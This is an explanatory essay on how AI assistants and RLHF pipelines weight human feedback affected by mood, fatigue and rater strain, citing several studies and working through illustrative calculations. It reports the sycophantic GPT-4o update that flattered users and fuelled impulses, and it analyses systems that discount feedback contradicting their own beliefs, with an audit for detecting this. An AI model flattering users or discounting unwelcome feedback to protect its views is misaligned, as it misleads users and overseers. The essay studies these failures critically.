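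Suppose the user dislikes the plans and complains about 80% of them. The assistant starts 80% confident that the user likes them and misreads half of the reactions that contradict its current view. While it thinks the user probably likes them, it perceives complaints on only 40% of evenings and approval on 60%, so its confidence tends to rise. It has about a 39% chance of becoming permanently convinced that the user likes the plans. Without the misreading, it would be certain to learn eventually that the user dislikes them.

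Discounting a complaint is milder than misreading it, because a discounted complaint still counts against the plans. If this user's complaints had half their usual weight, they would still outweigh the approvals by two to one, and the assistant would learn the truth more slowly. It would drift towards the wrong answer only if their weight fell below a quarter, the ratio of approvals to complaints. This threshold rises as complaints and approvals become more evenly balanced. For a user who complains about 55% of the plans, it is about 82%, so discounting only the complaints by a fifth would permanently lead the assistant to the wrong conclusion.

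## Systems that weight feedback by its presumed quality

Chatbot developers face a similar problem to the assistant's on a much larger scale, because they train models on feedback from many people whose care and judgment vary. Some researchers have proposed giving less weight to the feedback that seems least reliable, and a few have considered the mood or tiredness of the people giving it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual training in three stages. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then show people, called *raters*, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to give any answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from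 its earlier behaviour. The raters never see most of the answers that the reward model scores, so a mistake that many raters share can affect many more answers than the ones they compared.

### A language model that looks for bias

Developers usually give every choice the same β, the parameter for how closely people's choices follow their preferences. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Tiffany Horter and colleagues set β separately for each choice to reduce the influence of cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning. In their main example, people read that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most then think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This judgment can't be correct, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

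A second language model, called the judge, reads the question, the two answers and the person's choice. It estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a bias, and β is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

Here θ is a threshold, and k determines how steeply β falls around it. For their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used θ = 0.4 and k = 30. These values make the formula close to an on-off switch, with β falling from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5.

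Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions about eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, and CogBias supplied about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. For each question, they kept one biased answer and one correct answer, or in CogBias the least biased answer available. The raters were all simulated and chose the biased answer three times out of four. The researchers then trained a reward model and a language model on those choices.

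After this training, the language model answered 67.6% of the CogBias questions correctly, up from 42.4% before. When Horter and colleagues trained the same model on the same choices with a fixed β, it scored about 1.8%. On BRU, the model scored 49.2% after this training, compared with 9% to 10% with a fixed β. Its gain over the untrained model on BRU was 8.3 points, but the test had only 21 questions, so that gain could be due to chance.

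The fixed values did badly because no fixed β can give the correct answer the higher reward. With three biased choices for every correct one, the logistic formula fits best when the biased answer's reward is higher by ln(3)/β, so changing a fixed β only changes the size of the gap. If β varies between choices, the correct answer gets the higher reward once the β of the one correct choice is more than three times the β of each biased choice.

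The judge therefore decided which answer won. In another run, Horter and colleagues gave every question one choice for each answer, so the choices contained no information about which was right. The trained model still scored 82.7%, close to the judge's 82.2% accuracy in picking out the biased answer. The paper compares the method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a model trained on the judge's opinions alone. Such a model might have done just as well without any raters.

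The results also varied with the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the method beat a fixed β by over 80 points. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues added random noise to the judge's scores and calculated that the changes to β would still do more good than harm at an accuracy of 57%. Random noise is a mild test, though, because a judge that consistently mistook one kind of sensible answer for a bias would push the reward model in the same direction every time.

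### Why it matters that the score depends on the answer

The judge scores both the question and the answer the person chose. Horter and colleagues argue that a discount based only on the question would waste good evidence, since a correct answer to the Linda problem from someone who knows statistics deserves full weight. In their test on BRU, the trained model scored 9.4% when β depended only on the question, about the same as with a fixed β, and 54.6% when β also depended on the chosen answer.

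*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) also adjusts the logistic model for how likely a rater's choice is to match what the rater values. According to Horter and colleagues, this adjustment relies on signs that a comparison is difficult, such as the time people spend on it. Choices on easy comparisons gain influence over a reward model's scores for hard ones, but the adjustment can't reverse the majority on a single comparison, because both answers get the same β. Singhal and colleagues report that the resulting models give more weight to factual correctness.

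Discounting all reactions from tired users would work similarly, since the discount would be the same whether a user accepted or dismissed a plan. The method of Horter and colleagues is closer to belief-based trust updating, but it uses the judge's opinion instead of the system's own beliefs. On CogBias, the judge gives the two answers probabilities that add up to 1, with a higher probability for the answer that seems more biased. If it gives one answer 0.7 and the other 0.3, a rater who picks the first has almost no influence and a rater who picks the second has a β of 0.95. If it gives both answers 0.5, the rater's β is 0.05 whichever answer they pick.

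This is reasonable for the Linda problem because a proof shows which answer is right, so researchers can measure how often the judge is correct before they rely on it. Horter and colleagues also chose θ and k by testing which values best separated correct answers from biased ones. They used 20 examples of each bias to check whether the judge tended to score that bias backwards, and reversed its scores if so.

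None of this is possible when the question is what someone likes. Suppose three users in four prefer a short evening plan to a long one, and the judge treats this as a bias towards present comfort. With the values of θ and k from CogBias, the reward model would learn that long plans are better, even if the judge saw only a 52% probability that the short plan was the more biased choice. The arithmetic is the same as in the successful experiment, but nobody has a list of correct answers that would expose the mistake, and the method has already discounted the users' choices, the best evidence of what they like. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this problem when they fitted β because they already knew people's goals.

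Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what is true despite people's explicit feedback could be paternalistic. They say they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that people often accept a language model's answers with little questioning, so developers should not unthinkingly pass human biases on to it.

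The reply is convincing for errors about probability. It offers much less support for discounting reactions given in a bad mood, because the larger experiments on mood found only small effects on people's judgments. Even a large effect would not show which mood's judgments should count for more.

### Discarding what the model finds surprising

Researchers who train models on mislabelled data have a similar problem. They often drop the examples the model fits worst, or give them less weight. This works well if the errors are rare and random, because models usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions. But the model will also fit a correct label poorly if its own prediction is wrong.

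Suppose a model is learning from 10,000 photographs to recognise ripe tomatoes, and it learns early that ripe tomatoes are red. Of these photographs, 500 are mislabelled and 300 are correctly labelled pictures of ripe yellow tomatoes. Both groups fit the model badly. If its developers drop the 800 photographs that fit worst, they remove all the errors, but also every example that could have taught the model that ripe tomatoes can be yellow. The model then fits the remaining photographs almost perfectly, so the filter seems to have worked. Researchers call this kind of self-reinforcing error *confirmation bias*, after the human habit.

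With preferences, it is even harder to tell a bad label from an unusual one. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared human choices between chatbot answers in the Anthropic-HH dataset with the scores of several reward models. They found low or no agreement for more than 25% of the data. Some of the raters who disagreed with the models were probably careless, but others may have cared about something that all the models missed. A measure of agreement can't separate the two groups.

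Other methods estimate the raters' reliability and the quality of the answers together. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) does this because raters may rush, guess or lose focus, and Shejole and colleagues take a similar approach. Without known correct answers, these methods have to judge raters mainly by how well their choices fit the overall pattern. This can identify raters who answer at random, but it can also penalise those with uncommon tastes.

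In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) study rankings in which language models judge one another's answers. They warn that if a ranking treats all judges as equally reliable when they aren't, more data can increase confidence in a wrong ranking.

### When many raters are under strain

More data reduces the effect of random mistakes, because they cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with working conditions, which could push many raters in the same direction. People who label data often work long hours for low pay, and some spend those hours reading about abuse or suicide. If the strain makes them favour a certain kind of answer, collecting more labels won't remove that shared preference.

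Suppose rested raters would choose each of two answers half the time. If 20% of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the first answer by 0.15, the first answer's overall share rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the first answer a reward about 0.12 higher. The last stage of training can magnify the difference, because it multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing the language model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

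Labels given under shared conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are only about as informative as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average shift of 0.03, but it makes the shift harder to measure. Casper, Davies and colleagues also note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that mistakes can be correlated across raters.

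Discounting would help if developers knew which labels came from raters under strain. Giving those labels a quarter of their usual weight would lower the share in the example from 0.53 to about 0.51. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the available datasets rarely record anything about a rater's state, and some do not even show which labels came from the same person.

All of this is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have made no measurements, and they chose the 20% and 0.15 figures for illustration. They predict that raters under strain will favour answers that validate a person's feelings immediately and are slow to suggest coping strategies or professional help. Most of the evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers. The first planned study would put 200 prompts to three versions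 of a public language model. It would show whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, but not whether the raters' state caused any difference in style.

The figure of 0.15 may be too high. The replications on mood and life satisfaction found an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, which in the logistic model would raise a probability of 0.50 only to about 0.57. Even that shift would occur only if the mood favoured one answer over the other. But months of distressing work could affect people more than a few minutes spent recalling a sad event.

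Even if researchers did find such a shift, the labels would not necessarily deserve less weight. A distressed rater may understand better than a calm one what comforts a distressed user, but might also choose answers that soothe users at first and leave them worse off later. Researchers would have to track how users fare over time to find out which.

Developers could also try to prevent the shift. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that raters' preferences depend partly on how capable they think the AI system is, and that simple interventions can change those preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that fair pay, psychological support and limits on distressing material might make labels more reliable, as well as being better for the labelers.

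### Choosing people by mood and fatigue

A system could also use mood and fatigue to decide whom to ask. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Coimbra, simulated this for tasks with correct answers, such as recognising handwritten digits. A program chose one of 30 simulated people to label each item. One version used only each person's past accuracy, while another also used their current mood and fatigue.

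The second version obtained 37% more correct labels under one assumption about fatigue and 42% more under another. The accuracy of the model trained on the labels improved much less, by 2.5% and 3.7%.

Mortágua built the effects of mood and fatigue into the simulated people:

- **Mood:** accuracy rose or fell by 6% for each point by which a person's mood was above or below their own average, on a ten-point scale.
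- **Fatigue:** accuracy fell by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in the other after a person's first 50 labels, and by the same amount again after every further 20.

Mortágua took the figure for mood from studies in which happier people were more productive at tasks such as selling by telephone or adding numbers, and she reduced it to be cautious. She found no figures for fatigue, so she chose two that seemed plausible. The program then used the same rules, and the simulated people's exact moods, to predict who would do best, so, as Mortágua acknowledges, its success was to be expected.

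Some of the gain probably came from sharing out the work. A program that uses only past accuracy doesn't take into account whether its best labellers need rest. If one of them produced all 204 labels in a simulated work period, the simulation's rules would reduce their accuracy by 16% or 32%. Real labellers might lose far less, since the Swedish nurses did not become clearly worse over a shift.

Choosing people in advance prevents a system from discounting an answer because of its content. But the method makes sense only if the aim is accuracy. If the makers of an assistant asked only cheerful, rested users about evening plans, they would learn little about what people want after a hard day.

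Neither Mortágua nor Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measured a real person's mood. We know of no study or deployed product that weights feedback by people's measured moods. A company could do this without announcing it, since developers can describe the feedback they use without publishing how much each kind counts.

### Whether pleased users get the same scrutiny

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

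The update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

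Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The company had treated the testers' doubts as subjective, although thumbs-up ratings are also subjective.

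Flattery can make approval much less informative than complaints. Suppose, for illustration, that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and a thumbs-down to the rest. Each rating then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If flattery raises the thumbs-up rates to 90% and 60%, the ratio for a thumbs-up falls to 1.5, while the ratio for a thumbs-down stays at 4. OpenAI similarly says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

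Discounting feedback given in incidental moods, good or bad, would not have solved this problem. The pleasure was integral affect, because it came from the answers themselves, and many of the users may have been rested and calm. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would mean checking whether people who enjoyed an answer were still glad of it later. A system could also check whether people who reacted angrily to an answer still objected to it later.

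## Ways to discount without protecting prior beliefs

An assistant can check a user's reaction from a hard evening by asking again after a night's sleep. It can then compare the first answer with the second instead of with its own opinion. If it does this for many reactions, it can also learn how often people stand by what they said when tired, and base its discount on that.

### Asking again after a rest

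Suppose the assistant's makers find that users later repeat 85% of the complaints they made when rested and 75% of those they made when tired. The makers need both figures because, if they asked again only about the complaints made when tired, they might blame fatigue for the full 25% that users didn't repeat, even though users don't repeat 15% of complaints when they are rested both times.

A simple model turns these figures into a discount. It assumes that the user's opinion is steady, that the assistant starts from even odds, and that a rested answer matches the opinion with probability p, whether the opinion is favorable or unfavorable. Two rested answers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.85 if p is about 0.92. A tired answer that matches the opinion with probability q agrees with a later rested one with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 0.75 if q is about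 0.80. One complaint therefore raises the probability that the user dislikes the plans from 50% to 92% if the user was rested and to 80% if the user was tired. Measured in log-odds, the tired complaint carries nearly 60% as much evidence as the rested one, so the figures support a limited discount but not dismissing the complaint, which would leave the probability at 50%.

One user could rarely supply enough data for this. The makers would need about 250 complaints of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 85% and 75%, so they would have to pool answers from many users.

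The assistant also has to ask again about acceptances, because rechecking only complaints would bias the record in favour of the plans. Rechecking both helps show how a hard evening affects reactions. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier for the three kinds of evening, and even starting odds, a user asked again when rested would repeat 68% of both the complaints and the acceptances they, when rested, had given before. If hard evenings made reactions noisier, both figures would fall to 56% for reactions given on those evenings. If hard evenings made reactions more negative, the figure would fall to 59% for complaints but rise to 75% for acceptances. A user whose preference depends on their state might withdraw the complaint every morning and make it again on the next hard evening.

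Researchers have tried repeat questioning with film ratings. *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems*, a European patent application by Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2011), describes a system that asks people to rate films again and uses the answers to clean up its data. In an earlier study, the same group found that a person's two ratings of the same film typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars out of five (root mean square). If the errors in the two ratings are independent and equally large, each rating is off by about 0.4 to 0.6 stars. *Rate it again*, the group's 2009 paper for the ACM RecSys conference, reported "very significant accuracy improvements" from cleaning the data this way. It also found that asking someone to rate a film again can sometimes be worth more than asking about a film they have not rated.

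The patent application recommends asking people again about items they rated very high or very low. People are usually less consistent in their middling ratings, but extreme ratings affect the system's recommendations more, so correcting them helps more. An assistant might likewise learn most by asking again about feedback such as "useless" or "perfect".

The method for settling conflicts would suit the assistant less well. The system deletes the original rating if someone's two ratings are far apart, and otherwise keeps the one nearer the middle of the scale. Amatriain and colleagues defend this as the least risky choice, but it understates strong reactions. A user who gives a plan one star on a hard evening and five stars in the morning may have a preference that depends on their state, and deleting the first rating would remove the evidence of it. The assistant should keep both ratings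 and record the user's state beside each.

Asking again has other limits. People like to appear consistent, so they may repeat a complaint they no longer hold, especially if the assistant reminds them of it. The assistant can reduce this by hiding the first answer and mixing the question with others. The situation may also have changed. A user who complained at night about having to get up at six may have done it by the time the assistant asks again, and found that it wasn't so bad. The rested answer isn't automatically right either, since a rested person may misjudge what they will want on a tired evening.

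Many users won't answer. Suppose the assistant asks 100 users again about complaints they made when tired, and 60 reply, of whom 45 repeat the complaint. The repeat rate is 75% among those who replied, but it could be anywhere from 45% to 85% for all 100, depending on what the other 40 think. An assistant that treated silence as a change of mind would use 45%, which could be too low because the users most annoyed with it may be the least willing to answer another question.

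### Setting the weight before reading the reaction

A system can also fix the weight of a reaction before it knows what the reaction is. Before showing the plan at eight in the evening, the assistant might see seven hours of meetings in the calendar and evidence of a short night's sleep, and set the weight at 0.8. It then uses that weight whether the user writes "useless" or "perfect". This stops the assistant from treating a complaint as evidence of the bad mood that discounts it, looking for a bad mood only after an unwelcome answer, or picking a β for each reaction afterwards.

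Physicists take a similar precaution, called *blind analysis*. For example, someone may add a secret number to the measurements, and the team removes it only after deciding how to analyse them. *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends blinding to psychologists, with a data manager who disguises the data and an analyst who plans the analysis without seeing the outcome.

When the assistant's makers choose a discount rule, a colleague could give them records that show whether each user later repeated a reaction, but not whether it was praise or a complaint. They could then judge which states, such as tiredness or a bad mood, make reactions less reliable without knowing which rule would raise approval of the plans. This would prevent them from trying several rules and keeping the one that makes the plans look best.

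Forensic scientists have a stronger reason for such precautions, because they often know things about a case that should not affect their judgment. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early demonstration in which fingerprint examiners looked again at pairs of prints they had already judged. After hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, they changed 17% of their earlier judgments. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

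One remedy is to control the order in which examiners receive information. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, call their version *linear sequential unmasking*. A fingerprint examiner first studies the print from the crime scene and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that investigators blamed the error partly on circular reasoning, and that the FBI's laboratory then emphasized a linear approach more.

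Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extend the idea to expert decisions in general, because the same information can lead to different decisions when it is seen in a different order. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* bases the order on how biasing, objective and relevant each piece of information is. A pathologist should therefore examine the body before reading about the circumstances of the death.

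The assistant should estimate the user's mood before it reads the complaint, because the complaint could bias the estimate. But it should check the plan for faults before it considers the user's mood, because "the user was tired" is an easy excuse for not finding any. Since these orders conflict, two separate parts of the software could make the judgments, one with access to the calendar and sleep data and the other with access to the plan and the complaint.

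*Blinding to Remove Biases in Science and Society* (MacCoun, 2020) discusses both the promise and the limitations of blinding. For the assistant, the main drawback is having to set the weight without seeing the wording, which can reveal what annoyed the user. A weight set at eight o'clock can't reflect the message "6 a.m. again, really?", even though that message is clearly about the plan. The assistant can still use the wording later to work out which part of the plan to change.

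Blinding also doesn't fix a bad rule. If the assistant always discounts reactions after long days, and its plans are most crowded after long days, it will discount complaints about crowding no matter how early it sets the weight. Last week's plans may also have partly caused the mood it detects before showing tonight's plan.

### Treating praise and complaints alike

A rule about tired users should apply to their acceptances as well as their complaints. If the assistant gives a tired user's complaints a weight of 0.8, it should give a tired "yes" the same weight. This stops the assistant from discounting only the reactions it doesn't expect, and it is the right approach if tiredness makes reactions noisier.

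If a bad mood instead lowers ratings generally, weighting them equally is a mistake. The assistant should estimate the drop and add it back. Suppose the user's average rating for familiar songs is 4.0 on ordinary evenings and 3.7 on hard ones, while their average for the plans falls from 3.5 to 2.6. The general drop is 0.3, so the assistant should correct the 2.6 to 2.9. The remaining 0.6 concerns the plans themselves, which may be too crowded on hard evenings or come at a time when the user doesn't want to plan.

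The assistant must estimate how much mood shifts ratings from reactions to things it did not make. If it used only ratings of its own plans, it would find a fall of 0.9, attribute all of it to mood and conclude that the plans were as welcome on hard evenings as on easy ones. Songs are an imperfect comparison because moods may affect demanding tasks more. The assistant could also use reactions to something that takes effort, such as a long article in another app. Someone who would give a plan one star on a good evening can't give it less on a bad one, so adding the full drop back to low ratings would overcorrect them.

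### Limits on any discount

A minimum weight prevents the assistant from ignoring tired users. If the assistant is 80% confident that the user likes the plans, and a complaint is four times as likely from a user who dislikes them, one complaint at full weight lowers that confidence to 50%. The same drop takes four complaints at a weight of a quarter and ten at a tenth. At a weight of zero, no number of complaints would change the assistant's belief.

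The minimum weight can be fairly high because mood had small effects in the larger studies. A weight of one half would reduce the ratio from 4 to 2. A negative shift would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations to justify that, over four times the effect in the replications on life satisfaction.

A discount can reverse the result even if it has a minimum weight and treats praise and complaints equally. Suppose a user complains on 16 of 20 hard evenings and 6 of 20 easy ones, and accepts the plans on the rest, for a total of 22 complaints and 18 acceptances. If reactions from hard evenings get half weight, the complaints count for 14 and the acceptances for 16. The assistant then concludes that the user likes the plans, when the record mostly shows that the user likes them on easy evenings and dislikes them on hard ones.

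The assistant should also keep every discounted reaction in its original form, with the weight and the reason for it. If the makers later find that the rule was wrong, they can recalculate everything. The record also helps when a discount was right at first and later became wrong. The assistant could count complaints at full weight in a separate tally and try a shorter plan whenever the tally reaches a set number in a week, so that a discount doesn't keep crowded plans going indefinitely. The drawback is a longer record of the user's bad evenings, which the user should be able to inspect and delete.

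Some messages should never count for less. If a user reports that a plan left no time for their insulin, the assistant should act on the report however tired the user is. Suppose ignoring a true report would do 100 times as much harm as checking a false one. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the report has more than a 1% chance of being true, so the assistant should check even if tiredness lowers that chance from 90% to 60%.

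The same applies when users withdraw consent, though for a different reason. "Stop reading my calendar" is a decision about what the assistant may do, so it holds whether or not it reflects a lasting preference. The user can give permission again in the morning, but the assistant should not read the calendar until they do. This protection fails if the assistant mistakes a withdrawal for a passing complaint. A message like "just leave me alone" could be either, so the safer course is to stop and let the user restart the plans.

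### Letting the user see and set the rule

Users could choose how the assistant treats their reactions on hard evenings. It might count all reactions equally, ask again the next day, or give less weight to reactions after a certain hour. A monthly summary could show, for example, that the assistant gave 8 of the last 30 reactions less weight because of long meetings, and let the user restore any of them to full weight. This way, users wouldn't have to rely entirely on the assistant's judgment of their mood.

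An assistant that immediately replied to a complaint with "I'll give this less weight because you seem tired" would be making the remark that people resent, and would teach users to hide their irritation. A later summary of the discounted feedback avoids most of this and makes it easier to spot a pattern, for example that all eight discounted reactions were complaints.

Many people never change a default setting, so an assistant's makers can't justify heavily discounting tired or bad-mood feedback just because users could turn the discount off. Equal weight is a better default. A user who later chooses a discount will probably do so when rested, so the assistant should ask about the choice again when the user is tired or in a bad mood before relying on it.

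These questions take up the user's time, and an assistant that asks about every reaction could cause the irritation it is trying to measure. It could instead ask again about a random fifth of the reactions, which is about six a month for someone who reacts every evening. If 1,000 such users all answered, the makers would get about 6,000 repeated reactions a month. The choice should be random because a system that chose which reactions to check might again choose the complaints.

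Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, suggest a way to identify inconsistent users without asking them to rate anything twice. They measure how much a person's ratings vary among items that share a feature, such as films of one genre, and found that recommendations were more accurate for people whose ratings varied less. But discounting feedback on this basis could be unfair to people with precise tastes. Someone who loves dry comedies and hates slapstick will look inconsistent about comedy even though their preferences are clear.

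### An audit for bias

Auditors can test whether a system gives less weight to reactions that contradict its estimates. They need a measure of mood that doesn't depend on the reaction, such as the user's own report before the plan appears. They also need the system's estimate from just before each reaction, because later estimates already take that reaction into account. They then compare the average weight given to reactions that agreed with the estimate and to those that didn't.

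The table shows two invented systems with the same 400 reactions. Of these, 300 agreed with the earlier estimate, including 30 given in a bad mood, and 100 disagreed, including 40 given in a bad mood.

| Average weight | Rule based only on mood | Self-protecting rule |
|---|---|---|
| All agreeing reactions | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| All disagreeing reactions | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Agreeing, ordinary mood | 1.0 | 1.0 |
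| Disagreeing, ordinary mood | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Agreeing, bad mood | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Disagreeing, bad mood | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both systems give less weight overall to reactions that disagree with them. The first system does so because more of those reactions came from bad moods, and the gap disappears when auditors compare reactions given in the same mood. In the second system the gap remains after that comparison, which is the sign of bias.

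Auditors should still look for other innocent explanations before accusing the makers. The disagreeing reactions might come from worse moods within the "bad" category, which a finer mood scale would reveal. A system that learns how reliable a user is may also give surprising reports somewhat less influence even when it calculates correctly. In that case, its weights should match those of an exact calculation.

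Users would repeat surprising reactions less often even if all their reactions were equally reliable, so the makers can't justify the lower weights by pointing to the lower repeat rate. If a user has an 80% chance of liking the plans and each answer is right 80% of the time, the user will repeat about 76% of acceptances but only 50% of complaints. Bayes' theorem already accounts for this through the system's starting belief, so a lower weight would count that belief twice.

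A system can pass the audit and still be wrong about moods. The first system in the table gives every reaction from a bad mood a weight of 0.6, which is unjustified if bad moods don't make reactions less reliable or if the plans caused the moods.

### Counting every reaction equally

The simplest alternative is to give every reaction the same weight and collect more of them across different moods. This doesn't require detecting anyone's mood, and with no discount, there is nothing to adjust after seeing a complaint. It does lose some accuracy, and how much still has to be determined.

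If moods only add noise, weighting all ratings equally loses little accuracy. Suppose a user gives 20 ratings when rested and 10 when tired, and the errors in tired ratings are typically 50% larger. The best weighting would give each tired rating a little under half the weight of a rested one. Equal weighting would need about 35 ratings, in the same proportions, to match the accuracy that the best weighting gets from 30, or 45 if the errors in tired ratings were twice as large as in rested ones. The best weighting requires perfect knowledge of the user's state and of the size of the errors, so a real system would gain less from discounting tired ratings.

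Equal weighting relies on errors averaging out. Said and Bellogín assume this explicitly in their model, where a rating is the user's expected rating for an item plus an error that averages zero. They list the user's current emotional state among the causes of that error. To estimate the size of the error, they had 306 users of the film site Moviepilot give 6,299 repeat ratings. The error sets the *magic barrier*, a limit on how accurately any system can predict individual ratings. More data can improve the estimate of a user's average, but we can't use it to predict whether the user's mood will raise or lower the next rating.

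Collecting more ratings doesn't correct a general negative shift. If hard evenings lower ratings by 0.3 and make up a third of all evenings, the user's average will be 0.1 too low. If people mostly give ratings when they are annoyed, so that 80% come from hard evenings, the average will be 0.24 too low. The assistant can reduce this error by asking for ratings on randomly chosen evenings, or remove it by adding 0.3 back to the ratings from hard evenings.

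Equal weighting also fails when the user wants different things in different states, like the user in the earlier example who accepted plans on easy evenings and dismissed them on hard ones. More reactions in the same proportions would make the assistant more confident that it should show plans every evening. The assistant needs to record the user's state with each reaction and learn separately what the user wants in each state, while still giving every reaction full weight.

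Equal weighting works worst when the assistant has to decide quickly from a few reactions, most of them careless. If a user has dismissed four of the first five plans within a second of seeing them, equal weighting counts each dismissal as a considered judgment. The assistant could give those dismissals less weight, but it would have to discount equally quick acceptances too, and it could learn more by asking the user once, the next morning, whether the plans are worth sending.
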